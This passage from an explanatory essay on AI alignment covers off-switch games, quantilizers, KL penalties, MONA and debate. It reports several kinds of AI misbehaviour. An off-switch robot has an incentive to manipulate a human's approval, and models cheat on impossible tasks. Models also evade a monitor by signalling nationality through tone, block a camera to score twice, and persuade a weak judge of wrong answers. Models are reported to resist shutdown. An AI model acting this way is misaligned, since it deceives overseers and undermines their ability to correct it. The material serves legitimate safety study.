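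*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that deference can fail without any programming error. In Neth's version, Rob is an assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. Her answer could be misleading because she lies, deceives herself or speaks over a bad line. Neth adds that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero, as long as Rob is confident enough.

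In this example, Rob would still never be worse off for hearing Alice's answer if it could then choose freely. With a 2 percent error rate, however, it would book regardless of her answer. A system that always consults people could therefore still ignore what they say.

Neth also questions whether AI systems would always value information. The theorem that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated agent would probably allow for errors in its own updating. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can also rationally avoid evidence, because it might mislead them. This could make it hard to combine the cautious planning in inverse reward design with the incentive to learn in an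 assistance game.

### Replies to the objection

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, don't think a machine should always defer. For example, they say it would be irresponsible to give a toddler a big red off switch in a self-driving car on the way to preschool. They advise giving a machine as much uncertainty as the evidence justifies, because an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. On this view, the machine in the last row of the table behaves properly if the action really is 99 percent likely to be good.

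Neth accepts that ignoring a refusal can be reasonable if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to work without a correct reward function, and he thinks a correct prior is presumably just as hard to specify. This may be too pessimistic, because a prior can spread probability widely and leave the details to later evidence, whereas a reward function has to rank outcomes well. But a broad prior isn't enough. The machine also needs the right rule for interpreting the evidence, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this rule can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

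Even a machine that knows exactly what people want has another reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human may know some fact about the world that the machine lacks, and so recognise that its plan would be disastrous. This reason is strong for present systems but gets weaker as machines come to know more than their supervisors. Private information can also give a machine a reason not to defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) includes a game about deleting files in which a machine can do best by not deferring even to a rational human. A person who doesn't know that the machine has found a backup of a file might sensibly refuse to let it delete the original. The machine could tell them about the backup, but they would then have to trust its report.

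Even if failures of deference were rare, Neth argues, a single one could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible. Neth also argues that misleading signals about preferences are common enough to make the probability of failure substantial. A machine that recognises a possible disaster does have more reason to ask. If the bad outcome in the last row were worth −1,000 instead of −2, acting would be worth about −9 and the machine would defer. But its caution still depends on the probability it gives to that outcome. If it put the chance at one in 100,000, it would act again.

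Uncertainty about the objective can still help. A machine with reasonable beliefs and a fairly reliable supervisor will often defer, and Neth considers his argument compatible with the broad idea of teaching AI systems as they go along. But deference is not guaranteed, which matters for superintelligence because people may not survive a case where the system fails to defer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general negative result for agents that maximise a single expected reward, and responds by building in deference as a separate, higher priority.

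### Changing the proxy as the world changes

People can also correct a system without relying on its uncertainty, by replacing its proxy from time to time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add such replacements to their model of proxies that omit features. At regular intervals, the human looks at the state of the world and chooses a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the system off.

Without further assumptions, the only safe strategy is to switch the system off immediately, because in the worst case it ruins a feature omitted from the proxy, for a tiny gain in the proxy's value, before anyone can respond. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted feature only to free resources for the features in the proxy. Increasing the proxy's value then also increases true utility, at least for small changes, if the proxy contains the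 most *sensitive* features, which are those where spending slightly more resources adds the most true utility.

A stronger result combines regular updates with a limit on side effects. At each step, the proxy covers the most and least sensitive features, and the system holds all the others constant. Under the paper's assumptions, this process leads to the best feasible state.

In the website example, the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100, and a feature's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. The features with the smallest values are therefore the most sensitive.

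| Step | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Optimise revenue and diversity | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Optimise engagement and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Two proxies that each cover at most half of what matters reach the maximum of 20, while a fixed proxy of revenue and engagement ends at about 14.1.

Neth objects that this solution requires the measurements that designers lacked. Any feature may have to enter the proxy at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them. They also have to know each feature's sensitivity, which requires measuring true utility. The system must hold the omitted features constant, but people may be unable to tell whether it has. In the website example, someone has to notice that well-being is plentiful and engagement scarce, and know how much each is worth. If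 they can do that, it's unclear why they need a proxy.

His objection is strongest when a feature is impossible to measure. If measuring it is possible but takes a lot of resources, people might manage an occasional careful review even if they can't monitor it constantly. The result also suggests, as Neth accepts, that people can sometimes avoid harm by changing the proxy. He describes a weaker method in which they only need to know whether things are getting better or worse. They stop the system when true utility starts to fall, try to build a better proxy and start again. This may not lead to the best state, and it fails if harm appears only after a delay or if people can't tell whether the system caused it. It also requires a system that lets people stop it.

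This result is compatible with Marklund and colleagues' lower bound, which applies only to a fixed objective. Updating the objective can replace one very long message with many shorter ones, as long as each arrives before the system needs it.

### Computing the answer at scale

Even if an assistance game describes the right behaviour, a machine still has to compute it. Problems in which two players have different information are extremely hard to solve in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the assistance game to a problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information, in which the robot's beliefs about θ are all it needs to remember about the past. This makes the calculation exponentially easier, but the number of possible actions in the reduced problem still grows exponentially with the number of values θ can take.

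*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows θ. The method also does not assume that the human is perfectly rational. It made larger games solvable, and in these the human taught and the robot interpreted the lessons correctly.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) considers about 10^400 possible goals, whereas most earlier studies considered only a few reward functions. In its test, an assistant helps someone build a structure in the block-building game Minecraft without knowing in advance what the structure is. The study compares assistants trained with a new algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, to assistants trained with a carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both kinds of assistant worked with a simulated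 human that imitated how people play.

On structures not seen in training, the AssistanceZero assistant completed about 27 percent of the goal itself, while the simulated human took about 158 actions. The AssistanceZero assistant was more effective than the PPO assistant. This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully when it is uncertain which of an enormous number of possible goals is the right one.

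However, the number of goals overstates how much the assistant has to learn. Identifying one of 10^400 possibilities takes at most about 1,330 bits, or 166 bytes, which is less than the smallest of the illustrative lower bounds for a safe specification. A structure made of blocks also has a definite shape, unlike a goal such as a good society. The comparison measures how well the assistant helps, so it gives little evidence of whether such a system would let people stop it if its model of them were wrong.

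### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

A machine that asks before it acts might avoid irreversible errors, but its designers have to decide when a question is worth the interruption. In the off-switch game with a faultless human, the value of asking is 0.6 when the action has a 60 percent chance of being good, but only 0.02 when the chance is 99 percent. If each question takes time and attention worth 0.05, the machine asks in the first case and acts without asking in the second.

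That can be a sensible policy for a single action with modest stakes. But at a 1 percent risk each time, 1,000 independent actions would cause about ten bad outcomes. If such an outcome were irreversible and catastrophic, disaster would be almost certain. The machine therefore needs to recognise which mistakes are irreversible before it makes them. Inverse reward design offers a possible signal, since the machine can ask a question as well as take a detour when the candidate rewards disagree. The signal fails when all the candidates are wrong in the same way.

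Current language models do respond to an opportunity to ask. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated much less when it had that option. The models in that study had no explicit uncertainty about a reward parameter, so the result is better evidence for giving systems a way to ask than for assistance games in particular. The study also used tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, which may be easier to recognise than a plan that looks successful but has a terrible side effect.

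### When people answer too slowly or say what the system wants

Correction also takes time. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, improvement is guaranteed only if the system cannot move outside the region where the current proxy is reliable before the next update. Suppose a website's fixed proxy starts to reduce true utility after ten days. A weekly review would catch the problem in time. If the system worked a thousand times faster, the harm would begin in less than 15 minutes.

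Asking people about every action has the same difficulty. A reviewer who answers one question a minute for eight hours can deal with 480 a day. If a system takes a million actions a day, the reviewer sees about one in 2,000. The system has to choose which ones by estimating which are doubtful, so an action it wrongly rates as safe never reaches the reviewer. People could slow the system down, but that would make it less useful. They could also have other AI systems answer for them, but an AI system that predicts human answers is another proxy.

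People can also get the answer wrong when they do have time, as OpenAI's staff did when they saw no need to stop a suspicious test run before the Hugging Face attack.

A system may also be able to influence the human's answer. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game can always persuade the human to approve its proposal. Deferring is then worth the same as acting without asking. When the action has a 60 percent chance of being good and the human is faultless, the robot prefers an honest question, which is worth 0.6, to a persuasive one, which is worth −0.2. When the robot is 99 percent confident and expects the human to err 2 percent of the time, it prefers persuasion, which is worth 0.97, to honesty, which is worth 0.9698. The robot therefore has a reason to manipulate the human in the same cases where it would otherwise have ignored them, and the human's approval may hide that the robot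 made the decision.

Human preferences may also change. In the original assistance game, θ is static, so nothing the robot does can alter what the human wants. Neth sets this complication aside but warns that Rob might have an incentive to make Alice's preferences easier to satisfy, and that a working off switch wouldn't solve this. A designer would then have to choose between a person's preferences before and after the change, as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

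## Limiting how hard the proxy is optimised

Correcting a system takes time, and a fast system can do a lot of damage before people respond. A designer could instead keep the proxy and limit how hard the system optimises it. Premise 3, that a capable system maximises the proxy it is given, would then be false. The proxy is still flawed, so the designer needs the system to optimise it enough to be useful, but not so much that the flaws outweigh the benefits.

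### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a *quantilizer* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), uses the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash to illustrate the problem.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probabilities with which a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the base probability, and picks at random from what is left, in proportion to the base. If q is 1, it behaves exactly like the base, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximiser. (The definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also covers ties. Options tied at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities.)

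Selecting the top fraction makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base. If P is the base, Q the quantilizer and c(a) the harm that action a does, which is never negative, then multiplying by the harm and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(a) · c(a).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base. The proxy doesn't appear in this bound, so it holds however inaccurate the proxy is, and the designer doesn't have to list the dangers. *Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. An apple chosen at random is very likely safe, even if nobody can guarantee that any particular apple is.

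Limiting optimisation protects against proxies that are right almost everywhere but rate a disaster highest. Cross and colleagues cite their results on such proxies as a reason to build systems that limit optimisation pressure, such as quantilizers, instead of relying only on training before deployment. If the base causes a disaster once in a million decisions and q is 0.001, the quantilizer causes one at most once in a thousand decisions, while a maximiser would cause one every time.

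A one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster per decision adds up quickly for a system that makes many decisions. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the base. To guarantee an average of no more than one disaster per thousand such runs, the designer would have to set q to 1, and the system would not optimise at all. The designer could instead apply the method once, to a plan covering all 1,000 decisions. With q at 0.1, the chance of disaster would then be at most 1 percent, but the system would be choosing only among the top tenth of plans the base might produce.

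The harm reaches the bound only if every harmful action scores highly enough to be in the top fraction. If harmful actions score no better than others, the quantilizer causes harm at the same rate as the base. But some harmful actions score well, such as loosening the safety limits on an electricity grid to reduce the outage count.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that observes the wrong reward in some states. In the simplest case, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there. The best threshold is 1 minus the square root of the fraction of states with corrupt rewards. With 10 corrupt states out of 1,000, this is 0.9. If 100 states reach the threshold, including all the corrupt ones, the agent has a 90 percent chance of ending up in a state that isn't corrupt.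 A maximiser would end up in a corrupt state whenever one had the highest observed reward.

To set the threshold, however, the designer has to know how many states are corrupt. *Embedded Agency* leaves similar questions open for quantilizers, including how to estimate the expected error and choose an acceptable level of risk.

### What a KL penalty does

RLHF already limits optimisation by penalising KL divergence from a base policy. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the policy that results. If λ is the price of each unit of divergence, the best policy gives output z the probability

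π(z) ∝ π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/λ),

where π₀ is the base policy and r is the proxy reward. This is the Boltzmann optimiser with a power of 1/λ, so a smaller λ means more pressure. If the reward measured quality exactly, average quality would never fall below that of the base, however small λ was.

Gans gives an example with three possible outputs and a slightly wrong reward. The reward is 60 percent true acceptability and 40 percent a spurious feature, which raters favour although it doesn't make an output acceptable. A confident tone might be such a feature.

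| Output | Base probability | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

(Gans uses base probabilities of 0.49 for B and 0.02 for C. The smaller probability for C makes the penalty look slightly better.)

Under the base policy, the proxy correlates strongly with true acceptability (0.94), but the output with the highest reward is C, the worst of the three. The formula gives these results as λ falls.

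| λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 49% | 50% | 1% | 0.550 | 0.745 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.593 | 0.831 |
| 0.03 | 95% | 1% | 4% | 0.619 | 0.878 |
| 0.02 | 95% | under 1% | 5% | 0.621 | 0.873 |
| 0.01 | 87% | under 1% | 13% | 0.623 | 0.834 |
| 0.005 | 47% | under 1% | 53% | 0.631 | 0.636 |
| 0.002 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

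At first, pressure mostly moves probability from B to A, which is an improvement. Once B has almost no probability left, further pressure moves it from A to C. Acceptability is highest near a λ of 0.03 and drops below its starting value when λ is less than about 0.0065. Between the peak and the last row, the proxy reward rises by only 0.02 while acceptability falls by more than half, so someone watching only the reward would miss the decline.

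Making C ten thousand times rarer would let the designer safely apply only about four times as much pressure. If C's base probability were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, λ could fall to about 0.0016 before the average output became worse than the base's.

The correlation of 0.94 doesn't reveal the problem because it describes what the base policy normally produces. Neth discusses *correlated proxies*, a term from Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, which people use because they believe the proxy correlates with what they care about. He warns that such correlations are fragile and may vanish under optimisation pressure.

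A quantilizer does slightly better than the penalty in this example. With q at 0.5, it picks A 98 percent of the time and C 2 percent, for a mean acceptability of 0.89. It also needs a well-chosen q, since at 0.01 it would always pick C.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty limits the average distance from the base policy but sets no fixed limit on how much more likely a single output can become. This matters most when the proxy's scores for a few outputs have enormous errors.

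*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. Light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, are almost never very large, while heavy-tailed errors are occasionally huge. The paper shows that if the error is light-tailed, weakening the penalty can make true utility arbitrarily high. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward but achieve no more true utility than the base model.

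For example, suppose a policy copies the base 99.9 percent of the time and otherwise picks from the one in a trillion outputs with the largest errors. Its KL divergence from the base is at most 0.001 × ln(10^12), or about 0.03, so the penalty is tiny. If the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x², each of those outputs has an error above a million, which raises the average proxy reward by at least 1,000. If errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same outputs have errors of about 7 and raise the average by only about 0.007. Optimisation therefore favours this strategy only when errors are heavy-tailed.

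Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, but a policy that does no better than its base is not a catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' sense. If the base is safe, such a policy may be merely useless. The greater danger is that the rare outputs could also be harmful, and the penalty does little to discourage them.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of reward models with a discrete optimisation method and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They caution that heavy tails are common in the real world, so future sources of reward might have them. Trading profits are a plausible example, because financial returns include rare, extreme gains.

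A KL penalty can still be unsafe when the proxy's errors have light tails. In the three-output example, no error is larger than 0.28, but a weak penalty still lowers acceptability to 0.4 because the proxy overrates only the worst output. The light-tail result is more reassuring if errors are unrelated to quality.

The designer can also use a different measure of distance, such as the *chi-squared divergence*. This is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under the base policy, so it grows quickly when a rare output becomes much more likely. In the example with one-in-a-trillion outputs, it is about a million, while the KL divergence is about 0.03. The next table shows how likely a harmful outcome with a base probability of one in a million can become under different limits.

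| Limit on the system | Highest possible chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.5 | 2 in a million |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 1 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| KL divergence of at most 1 | about 95 in 1,000 |

The quantilizer in the first row also satisfies the other two limits, but those limits allow many much riskier policies too. These are worst cases, which a system would reach only if the proxy favoured the harmful outcome. "Staying close to the base policy" can therefore give very different levels of protection, depending on which limit is used.

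### Finding the right amount of pressure

Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation can be useful even with a very poor proxy. They start from the policies that do best without any information about the environment or what people want, and penalise KL divergence from an even mixture of them. Their λ multiplies the reward, so a larger value means more optimisation pressure, unlike in Gans's formula. Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, states that for any limit on the information in the proxy, however small, some proxy within that limit beats contemporary value when optimised with the right amount of pressure. This requires only that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others. Their lower bound implies that fully maximising such a proxy could still be catastrophic.

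The three-output example shows why light optimisation pressure can help. When pressure is very light, the change in true utility is proportional to the covariance between the proxy and true utility under the base policy. Optimising any proxy with a positive covariance therefore raises true utility at first, but we cannot tell from the covariance when the improvement will end.

The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and amount of optimisation pressure exist. It doesn't give a way to find them, and the improvement could be very small.

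One way to limit pressure is *early stopping*, which ends training before the system has fully optimised the proxy. Marklund and colleagues interpret both early stopping and KL penalties as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. Even stopping much too soon may achieve most of the possible gain. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling, going half the distance to the peak achieves three quarters of it. If the peak came at the best of 1,000 answers, choosing the best of 11 would achieve that much. But designers still need a rough idea of where the peak is.

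Neth's method, which he calls *chill optimization*, is to stop the system when true utility starts to fall and then look for a better proxy. He notes that Jacek Karwowski and colleagues suggest a similar early-stopping strategy for reinforcement learning. He also points out that chill optimization doesn't guarantee any improvement, since true utility might start falling immediately.

Even the direction of change can be hard to detect. In the three-output example, mean acceptability is about 4 percentage points lower at a λ of 0.01 than at 0.03, and people would need to make roughly 1,000 judgements at each setting to have a good chance of noticing the difference. Collecting that many judgements is feasible for a chatbot's answers but much less useful against a rare disaster, because the first evidence may be the disaster itself.

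People also have to work out why things are getting worse. Neth observes that hostile agents or a natural disaster might make the overall situation worse while a system is doing good, and people would then stop a useful system. Outside events could also happen to limit the damage from a bad proxy, but he thinks it would be unwise to rely on this, since they could just as well create conditions in which the proxy no longer works.

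Neth considers chill optimization a plausible remedy in public policy, although a failing policy may continue for legal or institutional reasons. He also considers it plausible for AI, provided that people can switch the systems off. There is some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, but he finds it unclear how much of this is role-play. He thinks ensuring that people can switch AI systems off is arguably easier than building the best proxy for every state of the world.

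Good results under low optimisation pressure are also limited evidence about higher pressure. According to *Embedded Agency*, the four forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear in this order as optimisation power increases: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. The adversarial form is especially hard to observe early, partly because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over. A designer who raises the pressure gradually might therefore see only small, familiar errors until a more dangerous kind appears.

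### Discounting uncertain rewards

Some recent methods limit optimisation only where the proxy seems unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to a reward when several estimates of an action's value disagree, which suggests that the system has little experience with that action. It also does so when human ratings of the action vary, which suggests that what people want is unclear.

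A simple version of this idea subtracts the standard deviation of the estimates from their average. Suppose three models all give one plan a score of 8, and give another plan scores of 15, 9 and 3. The second plan has the higher average, 9, but subtracting its standard deviation of 6 leaves 3. The first plan stays at 8 because its scores don't vary, so the system picks it.

Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer incidents of reward hacking than with standard methods in tests that included grid worlds and simulated robots. The method also kept safety violations close to zero when Singha added 10 to 30 percent noise to the ratings. But the ratings came from three simulated annotators, so the experiments provide little evidence about real disagreement between people. The tasks are also much simpler than the work people would want from a superintelligence.

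*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling, where the system chooses between finished answers. In either setting, a discount can target errors much more precisely than a general limit can. In the three-output example, lowering the reward for C by slightly more than 0.02 would make A the top-scoring output, and the designer could then optimise as hard as they liked.

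The discount works only if errors in the reward show up as measured uncertainty. Singha explicitly assumes that a function of this uncertainty bounds the size of the error. If all the raters like a confident tone, they will agree about C and the system won't discount it. Neth similarly points out that several proxies used together can still all leave out something people can't measure. Inverse reward design has the same weakness.

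A capable optimiser might even search for errors that the models share. If the system loses reward wherever the models disagree, the remaining high scores will tend to include cases where all the models are confidently wrong. Penalising disagreement therefore makes a flawed proxy harder to exploit, but it doesn't make full maximisation safe.

### What limited optimisation costs

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining a system's capabilities also limits the value it can produce. The loss depends on how good the rare options are. *From Curiosity to Caution* considers a model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve. Even a perfect judge choosing from N answers gains at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations on average. The average gain is about 3.2 for 1,000 answers and 4.9 for a million. That thousandfold increase in answers raises the gain by only about half, but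 it can also raise the worst-case chance of picking a harmful answer a thousandfold. In this model, a designer gives up little by limiting the number of answers.

Superintelligence is attractive largely because it could find options that people almost never would. Suppose the base distribution imitates medical researchers, and one in a billion of its plans would cure some cancer. To choose such a plan reliably, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion. If one in a million of the base distribution's plans does serious harm, the bound on the chance of harm is then 1,000, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1. Repeating milder selection doesn't avoid the problem, because if each quantilizer is the base for the next, ten rounds with q at 0.1 multiply the possible harm by up to ten billion.

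Gans shows that strongly optimising a model for one weighting of criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, can also make it worse under other weightings. He recommends keeping the general model intact where possible and applying preferences when choosing between its outputs. The score used for choosing is still a proxy, but people can replace it without retraining the model. If developers have to build the preferences into the model, he advises a larger λ.

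Every limit that keeps a system near a base policy also requires that policy to be safe. To be 95 percent confident that the policy's rate of serious harm is below one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million independent trials without any such harm, under deployment conditions. Human behaviour is a natural choice for the base policy, but it includes fraud, recklessness and honest mistakes. An action that is harmless when one person takes it can also be dangerous when a million copies of an AI system take it. A single trader who sells in a panic rarely moves the market, but a million systems selling at once could cause the crash in MIRI's example.

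The base policy could also occasionally launch another system that has no limit on how hard it optimises. If this option scored highly, a quantilizer would be up to 1/q times as likely as the base policy to choose it, and the quantilizer's limits would not apply to the system it launched.

Finally, developers may not limit optimisation if their competitors don't. Optimising harder raises the proxy score, which customers and investors can see, while any loss of true utility may come later or fall on other people. Each developer could have a reason to optimise harder than it would want everyone to. The limit on optimisation that Maier and colleagues call for would remove this incentive only if it applied to every developer able to build a dangerous system and others could check that they complied.

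## Judging actions, narrowing tasks and keeping the system correctable

Limiting optimisation still leaves the designer with a flawed objective over outcomes. The designer could instead write a less demanding specification, which might only have to provide a way to judge the system's next action, cover one small task, or ensure that people can correct the system later.

### Scoring actions instead of outcomes

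Marklund and colleagues contrast consequentialist objectives with *deontological* ones, which evaluate an agent's actions directly. A coding agent trained to imitate the engineers of an electricity grid would loosen a safety limit about as often as they do, however much this reduced the outage count. Such an agent is not subject to the lower bound in bits, but it would also copy people's mistakes and have no reason to do better than they do.

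In 2014 Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which can make more use of a system's own abilities. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur can suggest things Hugh would never have thought of, as long as Hugh would approve on reflection. Hugh doesn't have to rank possible futures of the universe. Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage than they would with a goal-directed agent. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, but he won't skillfully pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values.

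Hugh's ratings are still a specification, and he can get them wrong. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, Arthur takes the detour.

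Approval also becomes a dangerous objective if the system plans ahead to get more of it, because total future approval is an outcome and the system would be consequentialist again. An agent that maximised its total approval over the next year would have a reason to turn Hugh into someone who approves of everything, much as the recommender turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

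Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, present a training method that removes this incentive. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to reward at any later step. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) counts only

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward for an action and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The foresight that training rewards therefore comes from the overseer.

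MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through two or more steps that work only in combination. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.9 for being correct, and the code earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the easy ones. Ordinary training favours easy tests because it adds the two scores, giving 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones. MONA rewards the test-writing step only with the tests' own score, which is 0.9 either way, so the model has no reason to make the tests easier.

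In the experiment, ordinary training and MONA used the same supervision. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests and a high measured reward. MONA produced a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not do this, and it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

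The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the data that the original researchers released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

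### What approval cannot catch

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control its current approval, for instance by making a bad action look good. The method therefore does not prevent sycophancy or other single-step cheating. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The designer also has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which could severely restrict a superintelligence. MONA removes only the incentive that training provides, so a system that acquired a bad goal in some other way might still carry out a long plan.

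Approval also must not depend on the action's actual outcome. When the researchers let a frozen model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval, the model they were training learned to pass hints about nationality to the frozen one. This restriction is awkward because people normally improve their judgement by seeing how things turn out. An overseer could presumably learn from past cases, but only from those the system had not arranged to look good.

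Heath tested approval from trained classifiers, which is closer to what developers would have in practice. In the best version, the agent never cheated but achieved the intended behaviour only 11.9 percent of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may not have had time to learn either the task or the cheat. The result therefore shows little about whether learned approval would remain safe under more optimisation pressure.

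Even perfect human approval can rule out good actions that overseers don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. AlphaGo could safely go beyond human understanding because the rules of Go define winning exactly. With a flawed objective, a move that people don't understand might instead exploit the flaw, and MONA excludes such moves whether they are brilliant or exploitative. Farquhar and colleagues believe MONA could still exceed human performance, since judging a plan is easier than inventing one. In January 2025 they didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited.

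### Helping people judge

Approval would allow more if people could understand more. *Scalable oversight* is the attempt to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

In *recursive reward modelling*, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people train assistants on tasks they can judge, then use those assistants to help judge harder tasks. For example, someone who couldn't evaluate the design of a drug trial might have one assistant check the statistics and another look for earlier evidence. The person would use their findings to train a system that designs trials, and that system could then help with a harder task. Each round relies on a reward model, so errors can pass from one round to the next. If each round kept 95 percent of the reliability of the one before, about 60 percent would remain after ten rounds. To prevent that loss, people would have to catch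 errors faster than the process passed them on.

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides who won. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that a judge who couldn't solve a logic puzzle can still check a solution an AI supplies. Debate is meant for claims whose full justification is too long to check. If an argument has a million steps, one debater can say which half contains a mistake, then which half of that half, and after about 20 rounds the judge has a single step to examine.

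However, this works only if the honest debater can find the mistake. A dishonest debater might construct an argument that is wrong somewhere, though neither side knows where. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits prover-estimator debate, a protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, with progress on it.

Theorems about debate also tend to assume that the AI's advantage is computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that an AI is more likely to be ahead because it has learned facts about the world that people haven't. A judge can check a logical step on the spot, but may have to run a trial to check a claim about how a new drug behaves in the body.

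### Experiments with debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge, and checked for reward hacking. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model also acted as a critic, whose reward was 1 minus the solver's. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

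| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between the weak judge and the correct answers. Its effect on later training mattered more. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding the critic kept accuracy near its peak for many more steps, which is valuable because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

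The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. They think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions. The word limit fixes a bias the researchers could see, but a superintelligent critic might find others that they could not.

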